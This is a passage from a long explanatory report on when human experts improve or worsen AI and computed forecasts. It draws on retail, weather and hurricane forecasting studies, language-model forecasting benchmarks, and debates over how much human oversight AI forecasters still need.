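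Other questions in the same Metaculus series have resolved, including two that AI forecasters helped to settle. One asked whether a senior military leader on active duty would join an election campaign or accept a civilian executive post. Preseen gave this 100% and FutureSearch 99%, because Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty, which met the criteria. The Metaculus community gave it 7%. The other asked whether a company that had donated to a group linked to the president would receive a large government contract. FutureSearch gave this 92% and cited a qualifying contract, while the community gave it 13%.

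In these two cases, AI forecasters found public facts that a crowd of people had missed, whereas one might hope that experts would supply facts the AI lacked. The cases don't show how the political scientists would have done, since nobody asked them either question.

The AI systems' research could also mislead them. On four other questions, Preseen, FutureSearch or both gave a high probability based on past events that Bright Line Watch did not consider sufficient for a yes. The gap was widest on whether any state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, which Preseen put at 98% and the community at 3%. Political scientists had to judge whether the evidence fitted the question, and their knowledge may be most useful for this.

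The community's forecasts and the median AI's became much more alike once past events no longer counted. Their correlation was 0.30 for 2025–2026 but 0.88 for 2027–2028. Much of the earlier disagreement was about what had already happened and whether it counted, and an expert can help with that without being better at predicting the future.

### What could an expert know that the AI doesn't?

Experts may simply read the same evidence better. The neuroscience and X-ray studies tested this and found gains, but with older models.

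Experts have a more obvious advantage when they know unpublished facts. A doctor in an emergency room can examine the patient, while an algorithm may have only the records. Alur, Raghavan and Shah cite earlier research on emergency triage in which algorithms were more accurate than doctors, even though the doctors had more information. Extra facts don't make a person the better forecaster, but they can still improve the algorithm's predictions.

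If an expert knows a fact that the AI lacks and can write it down, it may be best to give it to the AI. A scientist who knows that a drug trial has stopped recruiting patients could add that to the AI's instructions and let the AI estimate the probability. Alur, Raghavan and Shah show that their method works with written notes as well as numerical predictions. To measure the value of the fact separately from the expert's skill at estimating probabilities, a team could run the same AI forecaster with and without the expert's note and compare the scores.

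None of these studies tested local knowledge, such as a resident's sense of whether a mayor is really popular. Such knowledge seems likely to help most where little is published online, because an AI forecaster can read local newspapers where they exist.

An expert may also know how an institution works in practice, including which deadlines officials take seriously and which threats they carry out. The Bright Line Watch survey comes closest to testing whether this knowledge helps. If the Justice Department announced an investigation or prosecution of a prominent opponent, the political scientists surveyed gave a 79% chance that charges would follow, but only a 7% chance of a conviction by 2030. Combining the chance of an announcement with the chance of charges gave 39% for the political scientists, 34% for Preseen and 36% for FutureSearch. Even if they are equally accurate, averaging forecasts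 this close together would improve the Brier score by at most about 0.0006. To find out whether institutional knowledge can add more than that, researchers would need questions on which official rules and usual practice point to different answers.

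## What happens when people may override a computed forecast?

An expert with information that an AI forecaster lacks can still make its forecasts worse by changing too many of them or changing them too much. Sales planners and weather forecasters have adjusted computed forecasts for decades, and their results cover far more forecasts than the experiments with language models do. However, they adjust statistical formulas, programs trained on past sales, and models of the atmosphere, which are not language models and do not use news reports as input.

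### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared professionals, who weighed the facts about a person in their heads to predict what would happen to them, with formulas that combined the facts. In the roughly 20 comparisons he had, the formulas usually did at least as well as the professionals. In one early study, a formula predicted how patients would respond to shock therapy much better than psychiatric staff did, even though some of its inputs were vague impressions of the kind staff routinely formed. People may have had trouble weighing what they noticed about the patients, even if they were good at noticing it.

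Later studies mostly agreed. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes the preface to a later edition of Meehl's book, which says that no more than 5% of 136 studies from many fields favoured the clinicians. Many of the others were close to ties.

These studies compared people with formulas. They didn't test a person who could see the formula's answer and change it, but Meehl discussed that case with a famous example. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then we learn that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would abandon that forecast, and the formula could hardly have allowed for the accident, because broken legs are too rare to show up in data on cinema visits.

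The override is right here because the fact is certain, it almost settles the question, and the formula omits it. People override too often because they treat much weaker facts like a broken leg. Suppose the professor only mentions being tired, and his tiredness lowers the true chance from 90% to 80%. Someone who cuts the forecast to 40% is right that tiredness matters, but would have been more accurate leaving it at 90%, because the cut raises the squared error, measured against the true chance, from 0.01 to 0.16.

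The formula may also already include the fact that prompts an override. If it uses the day of the week, someone who lowers the forecast because it is a Tuesday counts Tuesday twice. And a reviewer who looks for something special about a case will nearly always find it, since every case has some unusual details. People are slow to unlearn this habit because even a baseless override is sometimes right, as it would be on the one night in ten when the professor stays at home anyway.

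### Thirty million grocery forecasts

*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) is the largest study of overrides. It covers 30 million forecasts from 2019 at a European grocery chain, each for one product in one store on one day. A machine-learning system made the forecasts, and the chain's planners could change them. On average, the changes did not improve accuracy.

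Planners changed about 5% of the forecasts, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an account of the study by KLU, the German university where two of the study's three researchers worked. That is roughly 1.5 million changes, and only half of them made the forecast more accurate. Small random changes up or down would also improve a forecast about half the time.

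Results varied widely around the average. Big increases, such as doubling the system's forecast, were common and often wrong, while big cuts were rarer and generally more accurate. Khosrowabadi and Hoberg attribute the bad increases to optimism and to double-counting, in which planners raised forecasts for a discount or a change in the weather that the system had already taken into account. Planners were also more likely to adjust forecasts for expensive products, which is a sensible use of their time but doesn't mean they knew more about those products.

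Planners did much better when they knew about something outside the system's data, such as a local event or a competitor's plans. KLU puts the chance that a change improved the forecast in such cases at more than 70%. But if only 50% of all changes improved the forecast, those made without such knowledge must have helped less than half the time. For example, if a fifth of all changes used such knowledge and 70% of those helped, the others would have helped only 45% of the time.

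The same pattern appears at other companies. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and found that human changes typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Cuts usually helped, especially large ones, while increases were more likely to do harm. They found only weak evidence that people were using relevant information the algorithm lacked. People seemed to respond more to cues that had little or nothing to do with future sales.

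Sales data may make cuts to forecasts look more accurate than they are. If a planner cuts a forecast, the store may order less and sell out. Its recorded sales will then be close to the lower forecast, even if customers wanted to buy more. Shortages are less likely to explain the poor record of increases, because a store that ordered too much still has unsold goods.

Some of the changes were probably in the right direction but too large. Fildes and colleagues made the planners' changed forecasts more accurate by statistically correcting them for bias. A company could therefore keep its planners' changes but shrink the kinds that are usually too large.

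Training might prevent some of these mistakes. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* recommends teaching planners when to leave the system alone and how their thinking can lead them to overreact or underreact. Its examples of good reasons to step in are special events missing from the system's data, such as a supplier strike or a competitor's supply problems.

### An experiment with 1,888 products

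The grocery planners chose which forecasts to change, so the study can't show what would have happened if they had stepped in more often or on other products. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that avoids this problem. Working with a multinational consumer goods maker that supplies one of China's largest online retailers, the researchers randomly assigned 1,888 products to three levels of human involvement and kept each product at its level for 50 weeks.

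The forecasting process had six steps. For 873 products, the system (a neural network combined with ARIMA, the method used in the SAGE experiment) carried out every step. For another 746, people could intervene in the two main steps: estimating how much demand would come from this retailer and each of its regions, and deciding how far to trust the retailer's own forecast. For the last 269, people took part in all six steps. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience and did not know what the experiment was testing.

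Revilla and colleagues then compared the errors for new products (launched within the past six months) with those for established ones. The table shows the average error as a percentage of actual demand, adjusted for price, turnover and product type.

| Products and forecast horizon | System alone | People at two steps | People at all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks ahead | 81% | 100% | 199% |
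| New, 13 weeks ahead | 105% | 92% | 223% |
| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 159% | 135% | 78% |

People helped most when forecasting established products 13 weeks ahead, where their full involvement halved the error. They did the most harm with new products, where full involvement more than doubled the error at both horizons. Revilla and colleagues describe the established products as having low uncertainty, because forecasters had plenty of past sales to compare with what they knew about marketing plans, stock and production. They argue that people forecasting new products tend to see patterns in noise.

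This explanation is plausible, but "low uncertainty" is an odd name for the row in which the system made its largest errors. People may have helped there partly because those errors were so large. The opposite result for new products rests on few cases. If new products made up the same share of every group, people were involved at all six steps for only about 70 of them.

Limited human involvement looks like the best choice for a company that has to use one arrangement for all its forecasts. Weighted by the experiment's shares of new and established products, the average error fell from 58% to 50% at two weeks and from 144% to 123% at 13 weeks when people took part in two steps. When they took part in all six, the error was slightly lower at 13 weeks (117%) but much higher at two weeks (94%).

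There are two reasons to treat these figures with caution. Revilla and colleagues analysed only the results for the final week, in April 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted shopping habits. Their paper is also somewhat unclear about whether the 13-week figures are errors or ratios of forecast to actual demand. If they are ratios, a perfect forecast would score 100%, but full human involvement would still be best for established products and worst for new ones.

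The grocery study and this experiment conflict less than they seem. The grocery forecasts covered a single day's sales in a single store, where chance matters a lot and few people could know anything useful. The consumer-goods forecasters could learn in advance of their company's plans to change its marketing or move production, and such plans affect sales weeks later. Their advantage at 13 weeks may have come from knowing these plans rather than from a general talent for long-range forecasting.

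### Weather forecasters and models that keep improving

Neither retail study shows what happens to overrides as computer forecasts improve. Weather services have scored their forecasts for long enough to give some idea. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) reports results for a US government centre whose forecasters start from several computer models and then draw their own maps.

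The centre judges its rain forecasts by their threat score. This is the area where forecasters correctly predicted at least an inch of rain in a day, divided by the area where either the forecast or the actual rainfall reached an inch. Over two decades, the forecasters' next-day scores were 20–40% better than those of the two main American models. They beat the more accurate European model by 5–15%, and that lead nearly doubled between 2008 and 2012.

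The models were improving all this time. The main American global model's score rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. At that rate, it would have needed about 13 more years to reach the level the forecasters had already reached. An earlier study had estimated that the model was 14 years behind in 2001. The forecasters had kept their lead because better models gave them a better starting point. The yearly scores of forecasters and models rose and fell together, with correlations of about 0.9.

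That lead was over raw output, meaning what a single model produces before anyone corrects it. Raw output contains errors that recur, and a simple formula can remove many of them. For temperature, the centre updated its estimate of each model's bias every day:

New bias = 0.98 × old bias + 0.02 × latest error

If a model keeps forecasting two degrees too warm in some valley, a correction program's estimate of that error gradually approaches two degrees, and the program subtracts the estimate from the next forecast. A forecaster who knows the valley would make the same correction by hand.

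Human forecasters lost their advantage when the models' forecasts were corrected. In 2012, an automatic blend of several models, corrected for bias and terrain, was about as accurate as the forecasters on rain of an inch or more and was ready an hour earlier. It also matched them on rain of three inches or more, although many meteorologists expected people to be most useful in extreme weather. For maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead, the corrected average of the European model's runs was significantly more accurate than the forecasters. They were already choosing how to weight corrected models, so at that range they would probably have done better to use that average unchanged.

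Part of the advantage over simpler guidance also came from timing. The forecasters' preliminary temperature forecasts were 7–9% better than a statistical forecast issued eight hours before theirs, but only 4–5% better than one issued four hours after. Their advantage over one issued at the same time would presumably fall in between.

Forecasters improved that later statistical forecast by about 5% when they changed it only slightly, and by about 15% when they changed it by at least 8°F (4.4°C), which they rarely did. This is encouraging evidence that they could recognise broken legs. However, some of the large changes may just have moved the forecast towards a better model that they could also see. Novak and colleagues wanted a harder test against the best corrected forecasts before drawing firm conclusions. They advised forecasters to start from the most accurate guidance and change it only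 when confident.

Later figures suggest that automated forecasts kept gaining on human ones. Ruth, Myrick and Peroutka reported in *Developing the National Blend of Models for National Weather Service Operations* that a new automatic blend generally outperformed the US weather service's official forecasts, which its forecasters edit. They scored the blend against the same analysis of the weather that they had used to tune it, which gave it an unfair advantage. But Mass (2018), a meteorologist, showed weather service figures for temperature at individual sites, where the blend also matched or beat the forecasters up to seven days ahead. He added that the private companies at the top of an accuracy ranking had almost entirely stopped using people to make forecasts. Those companies may also have better models, so the ranking alone doesn't show that removing people helped.

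### Hurricanes: the newest comparison

Human judgement seemed likely to remain useful in hurricane forecasting, where storms are few and forecasters are highly specialised, and until recently it did. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of storms' paths beat nearly every model in 2025. The exception was a Google DeepMind AI system trained on weather data. It was slightly more accurate than the official forecast up to three days ahead in the Atlantic, and more accurate from two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific, even though the forecasters were having one of their best seasons on record there.

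The comparison includes only computed forecasts that were ready in time for the forecasters to use. The forecasters began using AI models as guidance that season, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. The official forecasts were therefore already partly human-plus-AI, but they still came second to the AI in predicting the storms' tracks.

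The gap had not closed by 2026, although the forecasters, who were new to these models in 2025, had had a year to learn to use them better. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that up to 6 September, DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% better than the official ones across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The exact margin could easily change, because a season has few storms and forecasts for the same storm tend to have similar errors.

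The forecasters compared more favorably on storm strength, with wind speed forecasts about as accurate as DeepMind's in both years. From 2023 to 2025, they were also better than the available models at predicting rapid intensification, a rare and dangerous event in which a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots within a day. But for most of those three seasons there was no DeepMind model to compare them with, so the result doesn't show that they would beat it.

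Some of the forecasters' loss of accuracy is deliberate. Computer models can swing back and forth every six hours, and officials who have to order an evacuation need a steadier forecast. The forecasters therefore move the official track gradually until they are sure a shift is real. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's average track error was clearly smaller than the official forecast's, but its forecasts jumped about while the official track moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

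Users benefit from steady forecasts, but steadying them may not need a person. If the jumps are noise, averaging the last few runs would reduce them and make the forecast more accurate. If they reflect real news, moving gradually means publishing a forecast that its makers expect to change in a known direction. A reviewer faces the same choice when deciding whether to publish the whole change after an AI forecaster moves from 60% on Monday to 75% on Tuesday.

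### What carries over to AI forecasters

In all these fields, people improved forecasts most reliably when they had relevant information that the computer had not used. An AI forecaster with search tools misses less of this information, so someone who has only read the news would probably succeed less often than the grocery planners with outside knowledge, whose success rate was over 70%. That rate may be a better guide for someone who has unpublished information or notices that the AI has misread the question.

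The forecast horizon is by itself a poor guide to whether people will improve a forecast. Human involvement helped most at the longer horizon in the retail experiment, but weather forecasters trailed DeepMind by the most at five days. The retail forecasters could know about their own company's plans for the coming months, whereas nobody has inside information about next week's winds. Similarly, an official who knows a ministry's timetable has an advantage in forecasting its decisions over an outsider relying on press reports, whether the deadline is near or far.

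Reviewers of AI forecasts have one advantage over the grocery planners. A sales program typically gives a number with little explanation, so planners can easily count a discount twice. An AI forecaster can write out its reasons, so a reviewer can check whether it has already considered a fact before adjusting the forecast for it. This should prevent the most obvious double-counting, though the written reasons may leave out something that affected the number.

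Grocery planners and weather forecasters could find out within days whether changing a forecast had helped, and many of their changes still didn't help. Reviewers of forecasts about world events get feedback more slowly, so they will find it even harder to learn which of their hunches to trust.

The retail bias towards increases may not carry over to forecasts of world events, where forecasters don't have a planner's fear of empty shelves as a reason to guess high. Reviewers could have other biases instead. Political scientists' past forecasts about American democracy were too pessimistic, and a reviewer with the same tendency would raise the AI's probabilities of bad events too often. A team can check for such biases by scoring increases and cuts separately, and by having reviewers write down which fact they think the AI has missed before they change a forecast.

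## What is human oversight of forecasts worth as models improve?

People may oversee an AI forecaster to improve its accuracy or for other reasons, such as keeping an official responsible for ordering an evacuation. Better models weaken the case for adjusting the AI's forecasts much more than the case for keeping a person responsible for decisions.

### When does overriding pay?

Suppose an AI forecaster gives an event 70% and a reviewer raises this to 80%. If the best available probability is 90%, the change improves the expected Brier score by 0.03 (0.20² − 0.10²). If it is 65%, the change worsens the score by 0.02 (0.15² − 0.05²). For a reviewer whose overrides are all like one of these, and where g is the share of good ones,

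Average gain per override = 0.03g − 0.02(1 − g)

Overriding pays only if g is above 40%. At 50%, each override gains 0.005 on average, and at 30% it loses 0.005.

Better models lower g because they leave fewer errors to find, while the reviewer keeps changing some sound forecasts. Suppose 200 of an AI's 1,000 forecasts have a large error. The reviewer corrects half of them but also changes one in eight of the 800 sound forecasts, which makes 100 good overrides and 100 bad ones. If a new model halves the number of forecasts with a large error, the same reviewer, working at the same rates, makes 50 good overrides and about 112 bad ones. Only 31% of the overrides are then good, and the average override loses almost 0.005.

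The errors that remain may also be smaller. If the new model halves their size, the best available probability in the example is 80% in the good case and 67.5% in the bad one. Raising the forecast from 70% to 80% then gains 0.01 in the good case and loses 0.015 in the bad one, so the reviewer has to be right 60% of the time to break even. Raising it by only five points would lower that figure back to 40%, but each good override would gain only a quarter as much as it did with the old model.

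Human review can still improve forecasts if it is limited to selected questions. Suppose 100 of the new model's forecasts are on a type of question that is difficult for it, and 40 of those have a large error of the original size. A reviewer who checks only these 100 would make 20 good overrides and seven or eight bad ones. The overrides would improve the total Brier score by 0.45, whereas reviewing all 1,000 forecasts would worsen it by 0.75. Good candidates for review are questions with ambiguous resolution criteria, questions on which several AI systems disagree, and questions on which the reviewer has unpublished information.

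Reviewers can't easily tell what share of their overrides are good, because a single outcome doesn't show which of two probabilities was better. In the example with equal numbers of good and bad overrides, the average gain would have a standard error of about 0.008 after 100 overrides. That is too large to distinguish a reviewer who gains an average of 0.005 per override from one who loses as much. A gain of 0.005 would be two standard errors above zero only after about 1,100 overrides.

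### How much supervision do AI forecasters still need?

De Neufville considers it settled that AI is useful for forecasting, and now asks how much people still need to supervise it. He used to think AI would struggle because it lacks the sense of how things tend to go that people get from experience. He now thinks people often rely on judgement because the proper analysis would take too long. He estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic in documents from Ethiopia's election board, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

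If he is right, reviewers should be wary of overriding the AI's forecast on intuition, because the AI may already have done the analysis that their intuition substitutes for. But he still lists flaws in AI forecasters and doesn't say how much supervision those flaws justify.

Good Judgment argues for "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". It uses AI for tasks ranging from writing questions to writing reports, but says it always keeps people involved in client work. Its main argument is that the hardest questions have little data and concern changing situations. Good Judgment quotes Hatch telling the New York Times that machines are "backward looking by definition" in such conditions.

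Taken literally, that argument applies to people too, since they also learn only from the past, and an AI forecaster with search tools can read today's news. A more defensible version is that someone has to notice when old patterns no longer apply, or when dramatic news changes less than it seems to. Good Judgment gives an example of dramatic news that changed little. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung sharply towards expecting the Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. But this is one case, chosen by a company that sells superforecasters' work, and it compares them with a market, not with an AI.

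Good Judgment also says that language models have not matched its Superforecasters in client work, though it acknowledges the sample is small. Even a large sample comparing the two wouldn't show that Superforecasters working with AI beat AI alone.

Alexander thinks AI systems already equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems. He thinks researchers need to learn how quickly this success fades on other kinds of question. He and Good Judgment therefore agree that the difficult cases are largely untested, but Good Judgment still wants a person involved in ordinary ones, while Alexander sees little need for one.

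A superforecaster quoted by Good Judgment says that humans contribute by knowing when the AI's calculations will be enough and when they won't. This is a good argument for selective review, but it assumes that the reviewer can tell these cases apart.

### How much accuracy is left to gain?

If AI forecasters stop improving at about the human level, a professional forecaster will remain a roughly equal partner, and averaging the human and AI forecasts can still help. If AI goes far beyond that level, fewer people will have anything to add. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander puts the odds at about 70–30 that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters.

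Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict the opposite. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they say that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error is unavoidable. Daniel Reeves supports a similar view with a 2010 study he co-wrote, in which prediction markets' errors were only 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for American football and 6% smaller for box-office takings.

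Alexander replies that sports leagues try to make games unpredictable through salary caps and rules that help weak teams recruit. In the football data, the markets' Brier score was only about 0.04 better than always answering 50%. On Metaculus, the Pros' score is 0.13 better, so world events have already proved more predictable than football.

To estimate how far AI could go, he uses a forecasting scale on which the average person scores about 0, Metaculus's Pros score 35 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. He then imagines that AI's final lead over the best people will be as large as some earlier advance. The last column shows the average probability that such an AI would give to events that a prediction market put at 50% and that went on to happen.

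| Earlier advance | AI's final score | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| From simple statistical models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| From professional forecasters to Samotsvety, an exceptionally successful team | 65 | 56% |
| From the best human chess players to the best engines | 85 | 62% |

Alexander calls some of this napkin maths, done partly with AI help. The three comparisons are only analogies, useful mainly for showing what a plausible gain would look like.

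A rise from 50% to 54% sounds tiny, but it would matter a lot to a reviewer. Suppose the AI is calibrated and half of these events happen. If v is the variance of its forecasts, then

Average forecast for events that happen = 0.5 + 2v

Improvement in Brier score over the market = v

An average of 54% means that v is 0.02, so the AI's forecasts are typically 14 points above or below the market's 50%. At 62%, v is 0.06 and the typical distance is 24 points. A reviewer with only the information reflected in the market price would find many of these forecasts strange. Moving them all to 50% would lose between 0.02 and 0.06 per question, several times what an average override gained in the earlier example.

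People could still add value even if models had a large lead over them. Teams that included people kept winning chess tournaments for years after engines surpassed every human player, and a weaker forecaster can still help if their errors are different enough from the model's.

### Questions that are hard to score

Most of the evidence about AI forecasters comes from questions that resolve within a few months. Many decisions depend on questions that take longer to resolve or never do. Without outcomes, nobody can measure how accurate the AI's forecasts are or whether human oversight improves them.

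A conditional forecast, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election, can be scored only if the condition comes true. Even then, nobody can observe what would have happened if the Democrats had lost.

Decision makers usually want a causal forecast, meaning a forecast of how much difference an event would make, and this can differ widely from a conditional forecast. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election, and the opposition wins 70% of the time if it is weak and 40% if it is strong. A recession follows half of the weak economies and a tenth of the strong ones, whoever wins. The chance of a recession is then 35% if the opposition wins and 23% if it loses, even though the election result has no effect on the economy. Someone who read these conditional forecasts as causal would conclude that an opposition win makes a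 recession more likely, when in fact a weak economy makes both more likely.

As a remedy, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Alexander that the AI could forecast every combination of the relevant conditions, then compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes/no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast but manageable for an AI. At least one company does something like this, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. A human overseer could check whether the AI has left out an important condition, but no outcome would show whether the overseer was right.

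The institute avoids the problem by forecasting worlds that can be run more than once. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. They could pause a game, give one civilisation 500 extra gold, and compare what happened next with and without it. In a larger follow-up study, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) replayed each paused game 1,000 times to estimate the true probabilities, then compared the forecasts of 24 language models with those estimates.

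Each model first forecast an event from a written report on the game, then revised its forecast after being given one fact about the game's future. When the fact mattered, the forecasts moved in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they often moved by the wrong amount, and on average the revised forecasts were no better than the originals. The revised forecasts had an average squared error of 0.119, compared with 0.064 for a simple baseline that used how often similar events happened in other games.

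This doesn't show that conditional questions are a special weakness. A forecaster who knew the true original probabilities and ignored the new facts would have had an error of only 0.015, so the models must have misjudged the games badly to begin with. The models also had no search tools, and Lee and colleagues mostly used the lowest available reasoning settings, so the best AI forecasters would probably do better.

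There is also little reason to think people would do better. In a small pilot for the earlier study, ten people forecast quantities such as how many cities a civilisation would have. Their average forecast was about as good as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

An overseer might also correct forecasts of rare events. In a city simulator, all 24 models overestimated the probability of rare events such as disasters. Their average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, while the true average was 1.5%. However, Lee and colleagues had picked these questions because the true probability was at most 5%. A sensible forecaster who couldn't tell exactly which events were rare would also have been too high on average, so this result alone doesn't justify lowering every small probability.

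### When a better model forecasts worse

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a kind of question on which better models do not forecast better. The argument that better models need less checking assumes that they improve on every kind. The researchers asked models to forecast quantities that had been growing faster and faster but might suddenly collapse, such as infections in an epidemic. The models gave a range of values with a probability for each.

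In Freeciv games, more capable models made better forecasts at the shortest horizon, where the rank correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.67. At the longest horizon they tended to do worse (−0.42), but they still did better on yes/no questions about the games (0.45). A yes/no question covers only whether a value will pass some limit, so a forecast that is a thousand times too high can score as well as one that is slightly too high. An organisation that picked its AI from a leaderboard of yes/no questions could therefore end up with one that is worse at estimating large losses.

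The same pattern appeared with real data, including US house prices up to December 2005, shortly before they fell. The more capable models recognised the growth but extended it too far. In a forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation but followed the trend anyway. Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. A reviewer who read the reasoning could have caught the error.

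Correcting such errors with a general rule is harder. Both studies used the same 1,339 measles seasons in American states. Merrill and colleagues found that the more capable models lost accuracy because their high estimates were too high. But Lee and colleagues found that the number of cases exceeded the models' 75th percentile in 82% of forecasts made 20 weeks ahead, when it should have done so in at most 25%. Both findings can be true if a few very large overestimates outweigh many smaller underestimates. A reviewer who knew only about the overestimates and lowered every forecast would make most of them worse.

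These experiments gave the models less help than a real AI forecaster gets. In many of them, the models were given only a series of numbers, with no indication of what it measured. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date of a COVID-19 series, the more capable models were again more accurate. Identifying hyperinflation series did not have this effect, even though the models had knowledge of the episodes. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions with percentile forecasts to ForecastBench in autumn 2026, which should show whether specialised systems make the same mistake.

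### Checking forecasts before the outcome

An overseer doesn't always have to wait for outcomes to find a fault, because some sets of probabilities can't all be right. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models about the next day's return on a share. In one case a model gave these probabilities, with returns measured in standard deviations:

- 40.00% that the return would be between −1 and 0
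- 38.33% that it would be between 0 and 1
- 81.67% that it would be between −1 and 1

The last figure should be 78.33%, the sum of the other two. Someone betting at the model's odds could bet on each of the narrow ranges and against the wide one, and make money whatever happened, which is called a Dutch book. Staking a third of a dollar on each bet would guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents, a third of the 3.34-point gap.

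Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest guaranteed profit for each of 15 models. Averaged over many sets of questions, it ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar staked. Models with more consistent probabilities tended to forecast more accurately (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91). Questions that linked two shares or several days made the forecasts less consistent, as did adding a news headline in a test on one model.

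The method could help an overseer choose which forecasts to examine, especially conditional ones, whose probabilities have to fit together. It can't show that a forecast is accurate, because a model that was certain every share would rise by exactly 150% would still be consistent. The method also doesn't require human judgement, since a program can do the arithmetic and send the contradictions back to the AI.

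### Forecasts about AI, and other unusual futures

Specialists may still have good reason to override a model's forecast when the subject is AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Alexander adds that the top human and AI forecasters have both made this mistake every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. One 5% event proves little, but an overseer can correct for a series of errors in the same direction.

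Alexander has also overridden an AI forecast himself. He asked two systems about the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centres, which his own movement is working towards. According to Astral Codex Ten, FutureSearch gave it 1% and Preseen 2.2%. He decided that the question was too unlike the ones on which AI forecasters had proved themselves, and stayed hopeful. He admitted that this looked bad, since he had just criticised people who would ignore AI forecasts.

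His reason was respectable, but overseers can dismiss almost any long-term forecast they dislike by saying "this question is unusual", and the outcome may come too late to correct the habit. He could make his override easier to test by giving his own probability and naming steps towards a treaty that should happen within a year if he is right.

A low probability also doesn't settle whether the work is worthwhile. If a treaty would do enough good, someone could accept a forecast of 1% and still support the campaign for it.

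### Choosing the question

Forecasters in a contest receive finished questions, so their scores don't measure the work of deciding what to ask. Hatch considers this work essential because an accurate answer to a badly chosen question helps no one. In trial runs, Good Judgment found that AI wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data, gave them ambiguous resolution criteria, and missed the political context that would have made them useful. The company gives no figures for how often AI made these mistakes or how often people do.

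Suppose a minister wants to know whether a new border policy is working. A question about next quarter's recorded crossings is easy to resolve, but the number could fall because fewer people tried to cross or because officials counted fewer of them. Someone has to find out what the minister means by "working" before a forecast can help. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, made a similar point at the June 2026 conference that Harvard Kennedy School covered, saying he wants researchers to start from questions policymakers care about, not from the academic literature.

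Choosing questions may not remain human work. Good Judgment is building its own AI tools to generate them, and Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten expects better AI forecasters to also be better at spotting risks that nobody has thought to ask about, such as a new pandemic. No benchmark yet compares people and AI at choosing questions, so neither Good Judgment's trial runs nor Alexander's expectation is strong evidence about who will do it better.

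### Deciding what to do

Even a perfect probability isn't enough to decide what to do. Suppose evacuating a town costs $10 million and would prevent $200 million of harm if a hurricane hit. Evacuation is then worthwhile if the chance of a hit is above 5%. Revising the forecast from 4% to 6% would change the decision, but revising it from 20% to 30% wouldn't. An overseer with limited time should therefore check forecasts near the threshold most carefully. Someone also has to decide how to weigh deaths, disruption and the loss of public trust if the storm misses, and a good forecasting record is not a qualification for making those judgments.

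Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, spoke about disasters at the same conference. She judges success by the harm avoided, so 4,000 deaths are a better result than 100,000. She is happy to use predictions up to the point of decision, but wants "meaningful human judgment and human responsibility" before officials deploy anything.

Her argument is about who makes the decision, and it would hold even if no person could improve the forecast. It doesn't give the official a reason to change the probability. An official who wants to be cautious can order an evacuation at 4% and explain why. Raising the forecast to 10% to justify the order would hide the real reason and distort the record of the forecasts' accuracy.

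To take real responsibility, the official needs to understand the forecast. De Neufville thinks the harder problem may now be using forecasts, because decision makers need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so. He sees this as an advantage of AI, which can keep answering follow-up questions, while reconvening a group of human forecasters is slow and expensive. That would leave the official in charge but remove much of the need for a human forecaster between the official and the AI.

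In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) warns that predictions can shape events as well as describe them. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. The forecast would then earn an excellent Brier score. Harford is also uneasy that some of the world's most powerful companies would control such systems. Whoever approves releasing a forecast should consider its possible effects, which an accuracy score can't measure.

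### Will there still be skilled overseers?

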